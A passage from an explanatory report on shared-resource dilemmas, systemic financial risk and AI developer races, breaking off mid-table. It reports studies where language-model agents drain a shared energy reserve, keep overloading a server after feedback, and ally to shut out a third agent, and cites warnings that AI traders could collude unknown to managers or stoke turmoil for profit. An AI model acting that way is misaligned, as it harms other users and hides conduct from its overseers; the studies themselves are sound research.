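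Patience reduces overuse more when users respond to each other's past behaviour. Suppose the two firms in the boat example agree to run three boats each and earn $18,000 each a season. If one firm breaks the agreement, its best choice is to run four and a half boats (one works half the season), which earns it $20,250. The other firm then goes back to four boats for good, and both earn $16,000 a season. Breaking the agreement therefore gains a firm $2,250 once but loses it $2,000 in every later season, so keeping the agreement pays if the discount factor is above 0.53. The threshold rises to 0.64 with five firms and 0.77 with eleven. This works only if firms notice cheating and no one knows which season will be the last. The same reasoning suggests that users whose survival is in doubt will overuse the resource, since a grower who may soon be bankrupt has little reason to save water for later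 years.

### Communities that manage their commons

In *Governing the Commons* (1990), the political scientist Elinor Ostrom collected cases in which users had kept a shared resource going for generations. The Swiss village of Törbel has had a rule since 1517 that nobody may send more cows to the communal alpine pasture than they can feed through the winter. The official who enforces it may keep half of the fines. In Alanya, Turkey, fishers drew lots for the best sites and then rotated among them daily, which gave everyone a turn and a reason to chase off intruders during it.

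Ostrom also studied groundwater near Los Angeles, where the problem was much like the San Joaquin Valley's. The city of Pasadena sued the other users of the Raymond Basin in 1937. By 1943 nearly all of them had agreed to proportional cuts that brought pumping down to what the basin could sustain. There were only a few dozen users, and each could find out how much the others pumped.

Ostrom found eight features that the lasting arrangements tended to have:

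- Everyone knows who may use the resource and where it ends.
- The rules suit local conditions, and those who benefit more contribute more.
- Most of the people who live under the rules can help change them.
- Monitors are users themselves or answer to the users.
- Penalties start small and rise with repeated or serious offences.
- Users can settle disputes quickly and cheaply.
- Governments respect the users' right to organise.
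- Large systems have several layers, with small groups inside bigger ones.

Some communities fail to restrain themselves, as Ostrom described in the Turkish fisheries at Bodrum and in the Bay of Izmir. In 2010, Michael Cox and colleagues checked Ostrom's eight principles against 91 studies and found most of them well supported. Such comparisons can't fully separate cause from effect, because people who already trust each other will find it easier both to write rules and to avoid overgrazing.

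Laboratory experiments avoid that difficulty by assigning people to conditions. Ostrom, James Walker and Roy Gardner reported in 1992 that, in a high-stakes version of their game, groups who shared a resource without talking earned about a fifth of the best possible surplus. Groups who could talk between rounds earned roughly three quarters, although nothing forced them to keep their promises.

Depletion can be avoided, but this is not guaranteed. In Copeland and Taylor's model, the outcome depends on a country's power to enforce limits, its harvesting capacity, and the strength of the incentive to extinguish the resource. Some countries in the model remain under open access permanently. Others begin to manage the resource once its price makes the effort worthwhile.

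### Cheating bacteria

Some bacteria depend on each other. When food runs out, about 100,000 cells of the soil bacterium *Myxococcus xanthus* gather into a structure called a fruiting body, according to *Antisocial Behavior in Cooperative Bacteria (or, Why Can't Bacteria Just Get Along?)* (2005). Some of the cells become hardy spores that can survive until conditions improve, while many others die.

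Researchers at Michigan State University reported in 2000 that some strains of the bacterium *Myxococcus xanthus* cheat. On their own these strains make few spores or none, but in a mixture with normal cells they produce more than their share. They exploit the normal cells' work in building the fruiting body. This differs a little from a fishery, where boats deplete the fish directly, because the supply of fruiting bodies falls when the cells that build them become too rare.

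Fiegna and Velicer (2003), in *Competitive fates of bacterial social parasites*, mixed cheating strains with normal ones and put them through repeated cycles of starvation, spore formation and regrowth. Some cheating strains became common and did little damage to the total population, while others persisted after a severe crash. In some mixtures the cheaters died out and the normal cells survived. In the worst cases the cheaters spread until too few cells could make spores, and the entire population, including the cheaters, went extinct.

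This harm was self-defeating and required no foresight or instructions. Selection within each mixture favoured the cheaters, and no other groups could replace the ones that collapsed, so only one of the two forces in Price's equation was at work. In later experiments, some populations escaped collapse. In 2006 Fiegna and colleagues described a cheating strain that had nearly destroyed its population when a mutation allowed one of its descendants to make spores alone. Infection Control Today's *Policing stops cheaters dominating groups cooperative bacteria* reports on an experiment in which cooperating bacteria evolved to suppress the cheaters among them.

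Cheating may also be less common in soil than in a flask, because laboratory cells usually grow on rich food. *Ecological histories govern social exploitation by microorganisms* found that a poor diet before starvation can reduce or prevent cheating.

### Four AI agents and an energy reserve

The first large test of how AI agents manage a shared resource was GovSim, a simulation that Giorgio Piatti and colleagues published in 2024. Groups of language-model agents shared a resource such as a fishery or a pasture, and most groups used it up, even though AI agents, unlike bacteria, can read a description of the resource and reason about next year.

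In *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) looked for the point where depletion begins and asked whether selfish agents could have avoided it. Four copies of the same model each managed one user's electricity supply. Each user had 7.25 kilowatt-hours (kWh) to spare by day and needed 10 kWh at night, so together they were 11 kWh short. They could draw the difference from a shared 60 kWh reserve that started half full.

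The reserve refilled itself each day by the amount

renewal = r × S × (1 − S/K)

where S is the energy in it, K is its capacity and r sets the speed. Renewal is greatest when the reserve is half full and stops altogether when it is empty. The researchers kept demand at 11 kWh and varied r, so that demand was 80%, 100%, 110% or 120% of the greatest possible renewal.

In each round, an agent decided how much of its surplus to store privately, how much to give to the reserve, how much to request at night and how much of its own demand to switch off, up to 3 kWh. If the reserve ran short, every agent received the same proportion of its request and bought the rest from the grid at a high price.

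Each agent had instructions to maintain its own "operational continuity", which meant keeping its user's power on, not keeping the AI model running. The instructions included a warning that heavy use would lower the reserve's future capacity for everyone, but no request to preserve that capacity. The agents could not communicate or see what the others had taken, and they did not know the game would last 24 rounds.

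The main result is the "reserve gap", the average shortfall below the half-full level, as a fraction of that level. It is 0 if the reserve never ends a night below half full and 1 if the reserve is always empty. The half-full level drops slightly if heavy use wears out some of the capacity. The last three rows of the table give calculated results for four selfish users with different discount factors.

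| | Demand 80% of peak renewal | 100% | 110% | 120% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.132 | 0.394 |
| Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | 0.000 | 0.005 | 0.241 | 0.455 |
| Grok-4.3 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.355 | 0.576 |
| Selfish users, discount factor 0.95 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Selfish users, discount factor 0.92 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.042 | 0.326 |
| Selfish users, discount factor 0.90 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.356 | 0.582 |

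All three models kept the reserve healthy when renewal could cover their demand and ran it down when demand exceeded renewal. Each model had ten runs per condition, and every run at 110% had a larger gap than any of the same model's runs at 100%.

At 120%, demand exceeded peak renewal by only 1.8 kWh a night. The agents could have closed that gap by cutting about half a kWh each. Instead, their requests over the first 12 rounds averaged 1.21 times peak renewal, and the reserve was practically empty at some point in 29 of the 30 runs. On average, this first happened in round 14 for Grok, 17 for Gemini and 20 for GPT. More than 93% of the electricity they had to buy from the grid came in the second half of the game.

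Raising the models' reasoning effort at 120% did not reliably help. Gemini's gap fell from 0.455 to 0.102, but GPT's and Grok's did not improve.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated two benchmarks to find out whether the depletion was avoidable. In the first, a planner chose a single policy for all four users to serve the group, and the reserve gap stayed at zero in all four conditions. In the second, each user looked after only its own supply, given what the others were doing, and the gap still stayed at zero when the discount factor was 0.94 or higher. Selfish users depleted the reserve only when they were less patient, and the models' results resembled those for discount factors between about 0.90 and 0.92. Selfishness alone therefore doesn't explain the damage, which differs from Hardin's account.

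The experiment can't establish that the models were impatient, because poor planning or a failure to understand renewal could produce the same results. One of the checks also counts against impatience as a full explanation. When the researchers sped up renewal and raised demand to match, selfish users with a discount factor of 0.90 had a gap of 0.193, while the three models had gaps of 0.63 to 0.72. The benchmarks are also limited, since they allow only policies that use fixed proportions, and the selfish one is an approximate equilibrium.

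How self-defeating the behaviour was also depends on the period measured. If each agent had switched off half a kWh each night for 24 nights, the group would have given up 48 kWh. The benchmarks count a kWh switched off as half as bad as a kWh bought from the grid, so this equals about 24 kWh of purchases. At 120%, the Gemini groups bought an average of 39.7 kWh, the Grok groups 28.4 and the GPT groups 16.8, not counting any demand the agents switched off themselves. Over 24 nights, then, draining the reserve was not a disaster, and for the GPT groups it may not have been a mistake. The larger loss would come afterwards, because an empty reserve does not refill itself and the group would be 11 kWh short every night. The agents were not planning for a known end date, so they had good reason to avoid this.

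### Hundreds of strategies

Four agents are few enough to reach an agreement if they can communicate. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studied groups of up to 256 by having models write strategies in advance. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini each described a strategy in words and then turned it into a short program. Half of the prompts asked for a selfish attitude and half for a collective one, with several synonyms for each. This produced 9,216 programs for three games, which could be run against one another with little computation.

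In the shared-stock game, each player takes either a small or a double share every round. If everybody takes the small share, half the stock remains and it regrows completely, but if everybody takes the double share, nothing is left to regrow. Claude's and GPT's collective strategies managed the stock well in groups of every size. Gemini's did well in groups of four, whatever the mix of attitudes, but in groups of 64 even a group using only collective strategies reached only half the possible welfare. A test on four copies of a model can therefore miss a failure that appears with 64.

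In this game, prompts for "collective" strategies oddly produced ones closer to the selfish set than to those written to be "altruistic", "benevolent" or "prosocial", and this was true of all three models.

The researchers then simulated 512 people who each choose a model and an attitude for their AI assistant and tend to copy others whose assistants earn more. They tested only groups of four and 64. Besides the shared stock, they used a game in which the group doubles all contributions and shares them equally, and one in which half the players must contribute to prevent a disaster. Welfare here runs from 0% for the worst possible total to 100% for the best.

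| Game | Welfare, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 | Collective users, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared stock | 91% | 56% | 15% | 19% |
| Doubled contributions | 65% | 40% | 4% | 11% |
| Preventing a disaster | 57% | 18% | 23% | 9% |

Part of the difference comes from how the pot is divided. A player who contributes $1 to the doubled pot gets back 50 cents in a group of four, but about 3 cents in a group of 64. Selection between groups is also stronger when the groups are small, because some small groups consist entirely of cooperators by chance and do well enough that other people copy them.

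Welfare depended on the choice of model as well as the attitude. In the shared-stock game with groups of four, 84% of users ended up with Gemini, and about half of those had chosen its selfish version. Welfare stayed high because even Gemini's selfish strategies do little damage in small groups.

Willis and colleagues present these results as showing where imitation leads, not as a forecast. Real users have habits and subscriptions, and may never learn how well other people's assistants perform. The direction of the results stayed the same when the researchers varied how strongly people responded to success, though the exact figures changed.

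### Competing for computing power

AI agents already share the computers they run on. In *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had five agents share a server with 20 units of computing power per round. Each agent handled one kind of task, such as images or code, and could request between 2 and 8 units. If the total came to more than 20, the server reduced every request, multiplying it by (20/total)².

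If all five agents request 4 units, they each get 4. An agent that requests 8 while the rest request 4 gets about 5.6 and leaves the others with 2.8 each. If all five request 8, the requests total 40 and each agent gets only 2. Under this rule, a selfish agent does best by requesting 8 whatever the others do, so this is a prisoner's dilemma. It is a harsher test than the energy reserve, where being selfish but patient would have been enough.

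The agents overloaded the server under all three prompts the researchers tried. They overloaded it most when the prompt put the agent's own task first, and less when it put avoiding overload first or didn't rank the two goals. After every round, the agents received a report on how much power each had got and how far the server had cut their requests, but some still refused to ask for less. The study was small, with three repetitions of five rounds per prompt. It suggests that asking agents for restraint helps somewhat but doesn't replace a limit, such as a fixed quota of 4 units each.

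In another test by Huang and colleagues, three agents queued for one processor. Each had a job with a six-hour stage and a four-hour stage, and could afford to finish it only during 20 cheap hours, enough for only two of the jobs. An agent that completed a stage could move another agent to the front of the queue. The first agent did this in four of six trials, but never for the agent already next in line. When moving another agent was free, the first and third agents tended to form an alliance that used all 20 hours and left none for the second.

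The researchers count this as a failure, and it was unfair to the second agent. But if the agents had kept their places, each would have completed its first stage after 18 hours, leaving too little time for any of them to finish. The alliance completed two jobs out of three, which is the most that 20 hours allow. The best use of a resource can still be bad for one part of the system, so the system's goal has to specify whether it is about output or equal access.

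### From games to real servers

These experiments leave out most of the conditions that Ostrom found to matter. The agents sharing the energy reserve could not talk, see what the others took, impose fines or change the rules. The strategies that Willis and colleagues tested could respond to how many others had cooperated in the previous round but not to which ones, so they could not single out a cheat. They also had no way to communicate. People manage shared resources badly under those conditions too. The results are therefore reason for concern about strangers' agents that meet only through a shared resource, but they provide little evidence about agents whose owners have given them a quota and a way to complain.

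Most of the models were also small and cheap, and they usually ran at low reasoning effort. Much stronger models exist, and Gemini's improvement with more reasoning shows that ability can help, but GPT's and Grok's results are a reason not to assume it will. Finding out how often agents will face this kind of problem at work, and how much damage they would do, requires observing real systems rather than a game with two choices or a reserve that follows one equation.

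Web crawlers, which are programs that download pages automatically, are an early case. AI companies use them to collect text for training models. Willis and colleagues cite small code-hosting sites that went down because so many crawlers were downloading from them at once. One of them, SourceHut, posted a notice about the problem in March 2025. The next month, the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, said that the bandwidth it used for images and video had grown by 50% since January 2024, largely because of crawlers, and that bots caused 65% of its most expensive traffic.

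A site's capacity is a common-pool resource, since anyone can use it and every download leaves less for other visitors. The crawlers follow settings that people chose, so this case is more evidence about companies than about the judgement of AI models. Heavy crawling is partly self-defeating for the companies, because they need websites to stay online and open, and many site owners have responded by blocking crawlers altogether. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for a large share of the web, began blocking AI crawlers by default for new customers in July 2025. This also shuts out companies whose crawlers had been downloading slowly.

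## Systemic risk in finance

Systemic risk is the risk that many banks fail together and that the functions they provide, such as lending and payments, stop. A bank can increase this risk by taking precautions that may make the bank itself safer, such as spreading its money over the same investments as its rivals or selling quickly when prices drop.

A single bank failure is usually manageable because other banks can take over its customers and loans. When many banks fail at once, few healthy ones remain to do this, and even sound firms may be unable to borrow the money they need to pay wages.

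### The diversification dilemma

Suppose there are two assets whose losses are independent. A bank with all its money in either one has an 88% chance of losing nothing in a year, a 10% chance of losing £2 billion and a 2% chance of losing £5 billion. A bank fails if it loses £1.5 billion or more.

If two banks each specialise in a different asset, any loss on its asset makes a bank fail, so each has a 12% chance of failing. Both fail only if both assets lose money, which has a probability of 12% × 12% = 1.44%.

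If each bank instead puts half its money in each asset, a £2 billion loss becomes a £1 billion loss, which the bank survives. It fails only if at least one asset has the larger loss (3.96%) or both have the smaller one (1%), so its risk of failure falls to 4.96%. But the banks now hold the same assets, so whenever one fails the other does too, and a double failure is more than three times as likely as before.

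By diversifying, the banks eliminate the 21.12% chance that exactly one of them fails but raise the chance that both fail by 3.52 percentage points. This leaves society worse off if a double failure costs more than six times as much as a single one.

*Individual versus systemic risk and the Regulator's Dilemma* (Beale, Rand and colleagues, 2011) presents a more general model of the same tension. Each bank divides its money among assets with random losses and fails if its total loss passes a threshold. If k banks fail, the cost to society is kˢ. When s is 1, ten failures cost ten times as much as one, so society does best when each bank makes its own failure as unlikely as possible, which is also what each bank wants. When s is 2, ten simultaneous failures cost a hundred times as much as one, so they do far more damage than ten separate failures. In the two-bank example, specialising becomes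 better for society than an even split once s passes about 2.6.

Beale and colleagues found that the expected cost of multiple bank failures depends largely on how exposed the banks are to risk and how much their holdings differ from one another. A regulator can calculate both from individual banks' holdings. The researchers suggested rewarding banks for diversifying differently from one another, which might make the system safer while reducing the need for extra capital, the owners' money that absorbs a bank's losses.

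The two-bank example has a solution of this kind. A bank with 72% of its money in one asset and 28% in the other can survive either the smaller loss on its main asset (£1.44 billion) or the larger loss on its other asset (£1.4 billion). It fails only if its main asset has the larger loss or both assets lose money, which makes it safer than a bank with an even split.

| How the two banks invest | Each bank fails | Both fail |
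|---|---|---|
| All in one asset, a different one for each bank | 12% | 1.44% |
| Half in each asset | 4.96% | 4.96% |
| 72% and 28%, with the same main asset | 3.2% | 3.2% |
| 72% and 28%, with different main assets | 3.2% | 1.44% |

Neither bank cares which asset is its main one, so a very small reward would get them to choose different ones. Real banks are harder to steer because nobody knows the probabilities this exactly, and losses on most assets rise together in a recession. If the safest mix is the same for every bank, a bank that chooses another mix takes more risk for the benefit of others, and the reward has to make up for that extra risk.

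### Forced selling

In these examples the banks' losses come from outside. Institutions that hold the same assets can also cause one another's losses by selling them.

A fund with £25 million of its own money might borrow £75 million to buy £100 million of government bonds if its lender lets it hold bonds worth up to four times its own money.

1. Bond prices fall by 1%. The bonds are now worth £99 million and the fund's own money is down to £24 million, so it may hold only £96 million of bonds.
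2. The lender makes a margin call, which is a demand for more cash or collateral.
3. The fund has no spare cash, so it sells £3 million of bonds and repays part of the loan.
4. Many similar funds do the same. If selling 1% of their holdings lowers the price by 0.2%, selling 3% lowers it by another 0.6%.
5. Lenders respond to the lower price with new margin calls, and the funds sell again.

The falls of 1%, 0.6%, 0.36% and so on add up to 2.5%. More generally, if funds may hold L times their own money, and selling 1% of their holdings lowers the price by m%, then an initial fall of 1% grows to about

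total fall = 1% / (1 − (L − 1)m)

When L is 4, the formula no longer holds once m reaches one third. Each round of sales then causes a price fall at least as large as the one before, and prices keep dropping until someone with cash starts to buy.

When funds sell bonds to meet margin calls, they can cause losses elsewhere even if no fund makes a mistake. The lender can seize the bonds of a fund that ignores a margin call, and a fund that waits to sell will probably get a lower price. A small fund's sales barely move the market, so it has little reason to consider the losses they cause elsewhere.

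### Britain's pension funds in 2022

Traditional British pension schemes promise fixed payments decades into the future. The present cost of those promises rises when interest rates fall, so schemes protect themselves by buying long-dated UK government bonds, called gilts, which rise in value at the same time. Many schemes could not afford enough gilts to match their promises, so they borrowed to buy more through liability-driven investment (LDI) funds, aiming to reduce the risk of being unable to pay pensions.

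On 23 September 2022 the government announced large tax cuts without explaining how it would pay for them. Gilt prices fell sharply, LDI funds received margin calls, and many of them had to sell gilts to investors who knew that more sales were coming. Five days after the announcement, the Bank of England offered to buy up to £65 billion of gilts, and it had bought £19.3 billion when it stopped in mid-October.

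Most of the schemes were short of cash rather than wealth. Higher interest rates had reduced the present value of the pensions they owed, often by more than their gilts had lost. The funds still harmed themselves, because their sales drove down the price of the gilts that they and similar funds had to sell.

The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (July 2026) compares the gilt sales of 2022 with those of 2026, which helps to explain the damage in 2022. After war broke out in the Middle East in late February 2026, hedge funds sold about twice as many gilts as pension funds and insurers had sold in 2022 before the Bank intervened, but the market kept working. The hedge funds spread their sales over a month, whereas the 2022 sales came within a single week and overwhelmed the buyers. In 2026, asset managers, insurers and pension funds were also willing to buy, and LDI funds held larger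 reserves than before.

Margin calls were also far smaller in 2026. The Bank of England estimates that institutions other than banks faced calls of about £0.4 billion on interest-rate derivatives between 27 February and 9 March, against about £13 billion in the 2022 crisis. But long-term interest rates moved less in 2026, so the comparison is an imperfect test of the new reserves. The gilts sold in 2022 were also more sensitive to interest rates, which narrows the gap in sales. Adjusted for that sensitivity, the 2022 sales were 80% as large as those in 2026.

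### Limited liability and rescue in 2007–09

The pension schemes were trying to protect themselves, but before the financial crisis of 2007–09 many banks took risks for which other people would partly pay. Limited liability means that a company's shareholders can't lose more than they invested. Suppose a bank's shareholders have invested £5 billion, and the bank makes a bet with an even chance of gaining £10 billion or losing £15 billion. The bet loses £2.5 billion on average. But the shareholders either gain £10 billion or lose their £5 billion, so on average they gain £2.5 billion. If the bet fails, the bank's lenders or taxpayers bear the other £10 billion of the loss.

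Lenders who expected to bear the losses from a bank's failure would charge the bank more or refuse to lend, but they have less reason to do so if they expect a government rescue. In September 2008 the US government let the investment bank Lehman Brothers fail, and a day later the Federal Reserve lent $85 billion to the insurer AIG. Congress then approved a $700 billion rescue programme. The economists Viral Acharya and Tanju Yorulmazer had pointed out in 2007 that governments find it hardest to refuse a rescue when many banks fail together. This gives banks a reason to make the same investments as other banks, because a bank that fails alone may get no rescue.

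Bonuses for short-term profit probably made the risk-taking worse, but incentives can't be the whole explanation. In 2011 Rüdiger Fahlenbrach and René Stulz reported that bank chief executives had lost heavily on their own shares in the crisis, and that banks whose chief executives had more at stake did no better. Many bankers seem to have believed that their mortgage investments were safe. Shared mistakes can produce the same pattern of failures as bad incentives, but making bankers pay for their losses would do much less to prevent the mistakes than to correct the incentives.

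### Finance and growth

Some economists argue that finance can also do harm without a crisis, by growing so large that it slows the rest of the economy. Banks help growth when they move savings to firms that can use them well. But they also compete with other employers for skilled people, and they may prefer lending against property, which they can seize, to lending to a firm whose main asset is its research.

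In *Reassessing the Impact of Finance on Growth* (2012), Stephen Cecchetti and Enisse Kharroubi compared 50 advanced and emerging economies between 1980 and 2009. Productivity grew faster in countries with more private credit until credit was about equal to GDP. Above that level, more credit was associated with slower productivity growth. *Too Much Finance?* (2015), by Jean-Louis Arcand, Enrico Berkes and Ugo Panizza, found a turning point at a similar level, which banking crises did not explain.

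Studies of this type fit a curve such as

growth = a + bF − cF² + other influences

where F is credit as a share of GDP. If b and c are both positive, growth peaks at F = b/2c, so the claim that a country can have too much finance depends on c being positive for the right reason.

William Cline disputed the evidence that too much finance slows growth in *Too Much Finance, or Statistical Illusion?* (2015). Rich countries have more credit, and they tend to grow more slowly than poor ones, which can catch up by adopting existing technology. Studies of growth adjust for income, but Cline argued that their usual method can still make finance look harmful when it isn't. When he used the same method but replaced credit with the number of doctors, research technicians or telephone lines, too many of each also appeared to slow growth.

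Arcand and colleagues replied, and the argument continued. Cline's test is a good reason not to treat 100% of GDP as a limit, but it doesn't show that a huge financial sector is harmless. Comparing industries within a country avoids part of the problem. Cecchetti and Kharroubi (2015) found that when finance grows quickly, industries that do a lot of research suffer most. Competition for skilled workers could explain this, but a property boom could also cause both the growth in finance and the trouble in other industries. The evidence that finance slows growth in ordinary years is therefore much weaker than the evidence that forced selling does damage.

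### AI agents in markets

Firms that use similar AI models might resemble the two banks with the same holdings. The Bank of England warned in *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025) that firms relying on a few models or datasets could take similar positions and then sell together. AI systems might also learn that turmoil is profitable and act to make it more likely, or collude without their managers knowing. But the Bank also said that better risk management could leave fewer funds exposed to a sudden price fall, and that more personal investment advice could make portfolios less alike.

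Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, said in a June speech, *Agents of change* (2026), that AI agents could amplify market swings if they respond alike to the same triggers, especially if their objectives drift from their original ones. The Bank noted in its November assessment that agents could speed up withdrawals of deposits and investments even if each one worked as intended, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026).

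Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr has also warned that AI agents acting for bank customers could accelerate bank runs, as CNA reports in *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system*. Even without such agents, customers of Silicon Valley Bank withdrew $42 billion in one day in March 2023.

Breeden and Barr described what could happen, and neither identified a market crisis that AI agents had caused. In April, Breeden wrote in a letter to Parliament that firms had not yet adopted advanced AI in a way that would present systemic risk (*Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, 2026). News about AI had contributed to a fall in software shares earlier in the year, but that is different from AI agents trading. By July, the Bank of England had evidence that trading firms were using more autonomous systems mainly for research, coding and surveillance.

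The Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority, another UK regulator, published a survey of AI use in October 2026. Of the firms that answered in full, 80% had deployed AI agents, mostly to support human decisions, and only 2% had deployed any with broad autonomy. Even counting planned uses, fewer than 10% expected agents to carry out trades, start payments or approve outcomes for customers, according to Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026). Only 105 firms answered in full, and the results describe those firms, not the whole sector, according to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026). A few large trading firms outside the survey could be much further ahead and might be enough to move a market.

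Firms already depend on the same suppliers. The three largest AI model providers accounted for 54% of the relationships firms reported with such providers. But two firms can use the same model with different data and instructions, so this figure doesn't measure how similarly they would trade.

#### Experiments on herding

Herding means following other traders instead of one's own information. Lee (2026) tested for herding among 32 AI traders, in sessions of eight, using a design that Marco Cipriani and Antonio Guarino used with people in 2009. Each trader received a private hint about an asset's value and could see earlier trades.

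In one version, the price already reflected everything traders could learn from earlier trades, so copying those trades gained nothing. In another, the market maker, who sets the price, assumed only a 14% chance that an earlier trade came from someone with useful information. The traders knew the chance was 95%. The price therefore responded too little to each purchase, and after several purchases, even a trader with an unfavorable hint about the asset's value could expect to profit by buying.

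The AI traders relied mostly on their own hints and herded less than people do. When explicitly instructed to maximise profit, however, they could be made to herd when herding was profitable. Each trader's decision was the average of answers from four models, all now superseded. This averaging is a weakness because it hides differences between models, which could stop real agents from moving together.

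*LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) found that traders run by large language models (LLMs) were more disciplined than people. They gave more weight to what an asset was really worth, and their markets did not produce the large bubbles that appear in experiments with people. Their written strategies also varied less than people's. The diversification dilemma might therefore apply to them, because traders who each make fewer mistakes can still do more damage together if they make the same ones.

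AI agents could also harm markets without herding. Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (2026) describes research on how well-informed AI speculators could coordinate to manipulate investors who buy when prices rise and sell when they fall. In *Project Logos* (2026), the Bank for International Settlements is working with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank to simulate a market in which AI agents manage portfolios.

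#### The flash crash of 2010

Automated trading did observable harm long before anyone used language models for it. On 6 May 2010, according to US regulators, an investment firm used a program to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, tied to an index of American shares. The program was set to keep its sales at 9% of recent trading volume, whatever the price. Other automated traders began rapidly trading the contracts among themselves. This raised the volume, so the program sold faster even as real buyers became scarcer.

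Share indices that were already down on the day fell another 5 to 6% within minutes. An automatic safeguard then stopped trading in the contracts for five seconds, and prices soon began to recover. Researchers dispute how much of the fall the trading program caused, and prosecutors later charged a London trader with manipulating the market that day. But the program followed its instructions, and its designers had evidently not considered how other programs would affect the number it was tracking.

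### Rules for the whole system

Traditional bank regulation checks whether each institution is safe. Two banks that each split their money evenly between the same assets would do well on this check. Macroprudential rules are meant to protect the system as a whole. For example, regulators make the largest banks hold extra capital, and they can ask all banks to build up a reserve in good times and let them draw on it in a crisis. In the UK, this reserve stood at 2% of banks' risk-weighted assets in July 2026.

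A small reserve can interrupt forced selling. If the funds in the bond example had started with the same £100 million of bonds but £28 million of their own money instead of £25 million, prices could have fallen by 4% before anyone had to sell. A fund that keeps more in reserve gives up some profit, while much of the benefit goes to other funds, because they don't have to sell at lower prices. Funds left to themselves will therefore tend to hold too little in reserve, as growers tend to pump too much. In 2023 the Bank of England recommended that LDI funds be able to withstand a rise in gilt yields of at least 2.5 percentage points.

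The calmer gilt market of 2026 suggests that larger reserves helped. In a broader study of 119 countries between 2000 and 2013, Eugenio Cerutti, Stijn Claessens and Luc Laeven found that credit, especially to households, grew more slowly in countries that used macroprudential policies more. The effect was weaker in rich and financially open economies. Slower credit growth is a proxy for safety, and severe crises are too rare for anyone to measure directly how many these policies prevent.

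Borrowing can also move to institutions that a rule does not cover. When British regulators tightened capital requirements for individual banks before 2008, exempt branches of foreign banks replaced about a third of the lost lending, according to a 2014 study by Shekhar Aiyar, Charles Calomiris and Tomasz Wieladek. Institutions other than banks now hold around half of the UK's financial assets. Hedge funds' net borrowing against gilts was about £85 billion in late June 2026. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (November 2026) cites market intelligence that French government bond yields rose partly because hedge funds cut back their borrowing. Effects on other markets were limited.

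Rules can create the similarity that makes a system fragile. If regulators treat one type of bond as safe, many banks will hold it, and if they approve one method for measuring risk, many banks will share its errors. Beale and colleagues suggested rewarding banks for holding different assets from one another, which would counter this similarity. Such a rule would be harder to run than an ordinary capital rule, because a bank's charge would depend on its rivals' holdings and would change when those holdings changed.

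Safety rules also come under pressure when nothing has gone wrong for a while. In July 2026 the Bank of England proposed lowering leverage requirements for large, mainly domestic banks by about 0.2 percentage points, according to LBC's *Rapid AI advances increasing financial stability risks, Bank of England warns* (2026). These requirements limit how much banks can borrow relative to their capital, and the industry had complained that they were too tight. The Bank of England argues that the package will make capital easier to use in a crisis, when banks might otherwise cut lending to preserve it. That aim is reasonable, but it can be met without reducing capital overall.

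The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates regulators internationally, has proposed that firms limit what AI agents may do and require human approval for high-risk actions, such as transactions above a certain size. TechCentral's *FSB urges banks to rein in AI agents* (2026) reports that the guidelines are not binding. A human reviewer could catch an agent that has misunderstood its task, but would do less to prevent forced selling, because the reviewer might correctly conclude that the firm needs the cash from each sale.

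Breeden suggested considering market-wide measures, including agents with public goals built into their objectives and safeguards similar to circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices move too far. A halt gives people time to find out what is happening and buyers time to arrive, as in 2010. But expecting a halt can also make traders rush to sell before it begins. China introduced a circuit breaker for its stock markets in January 2016, and regulators suspended it after it closed the markets early twice in the first four trading days.

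## Race dynamics among AI developers

Companies that build the most capable AI models can end up in a race, in which each gives up caution for fear of falling behind. A developer that spends three extra months testing a model may lose customers to a rival that skips the tests. Traders who expect a market to close early are in a similar race, and sell without waiting to find out what their shares are worth.

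Competitors don't always trade safety for speed. When two bakeries undercut each other's prices, they give up profit but their customers benefit. They would be racing if each skipped its oven inspection to open earlier, and if they shared a building, a fire in one could destroy both.

A race among AI developers differs from the overuse of a shared resource. Boats deplete a fishery gradually, and each extra boat adds to the damage. In a race, one careless developer may be enough to cause a disaster, which can harm careful developers as badly as anyone else. Researchers who model AI races take it as an assumption that AI could do harm on that scale, and they study how competition changes the odds.

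### Racing to the precipice

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, set out the best-known model:

1. Each of n teams has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and µ.
2. Each chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (full precautions).
3. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins and builds the first powerful AI.
4. With probability s, the winner's AI works, which is worth 1 to the winner. Otherwise there is a disaster, which is worth 0 to everyone.
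5. A team that loses to a successful rival gets 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. At e = 0, nobody minds who wins.

Suppose two teams race with µ = 1 and e = 1, and neither knows its own or its rival's capability. If both take full precautions, there is no disaster and each has a 50% chance of success. If only one team cuts its safety, to about 82%, it wins two times in three. Its chance of success rises to about 54%, and its rival's falls to 33%.

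The rival has the same temptation, and the only equilibrium is for both to choose 50% safety. At that level, cutting safety by another percentage point would raise a team's chance of winning by about one point. Because only half of wins succeed, this would add half a point to the team's chance of success. The cut would also subtract half a point, because the team would win half the time anyway and would now be slightly less safe when it did. Each team ends up with a 25% chance of success, half of what it would have had if both had been careful, and the chance of disaster is 50%.

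When nobody knows any team's capability, the general result is

chance of disaster = 1 − µ/(en)

or zero if µ is at least as large as en. More teams and more enmity therefore raise the risk, and it falls when capability matters more, because cutting corners then gains a team less. The table applies the formulas for all three states of knowledge to a few cases:

| Case | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
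|---|---|---|---|
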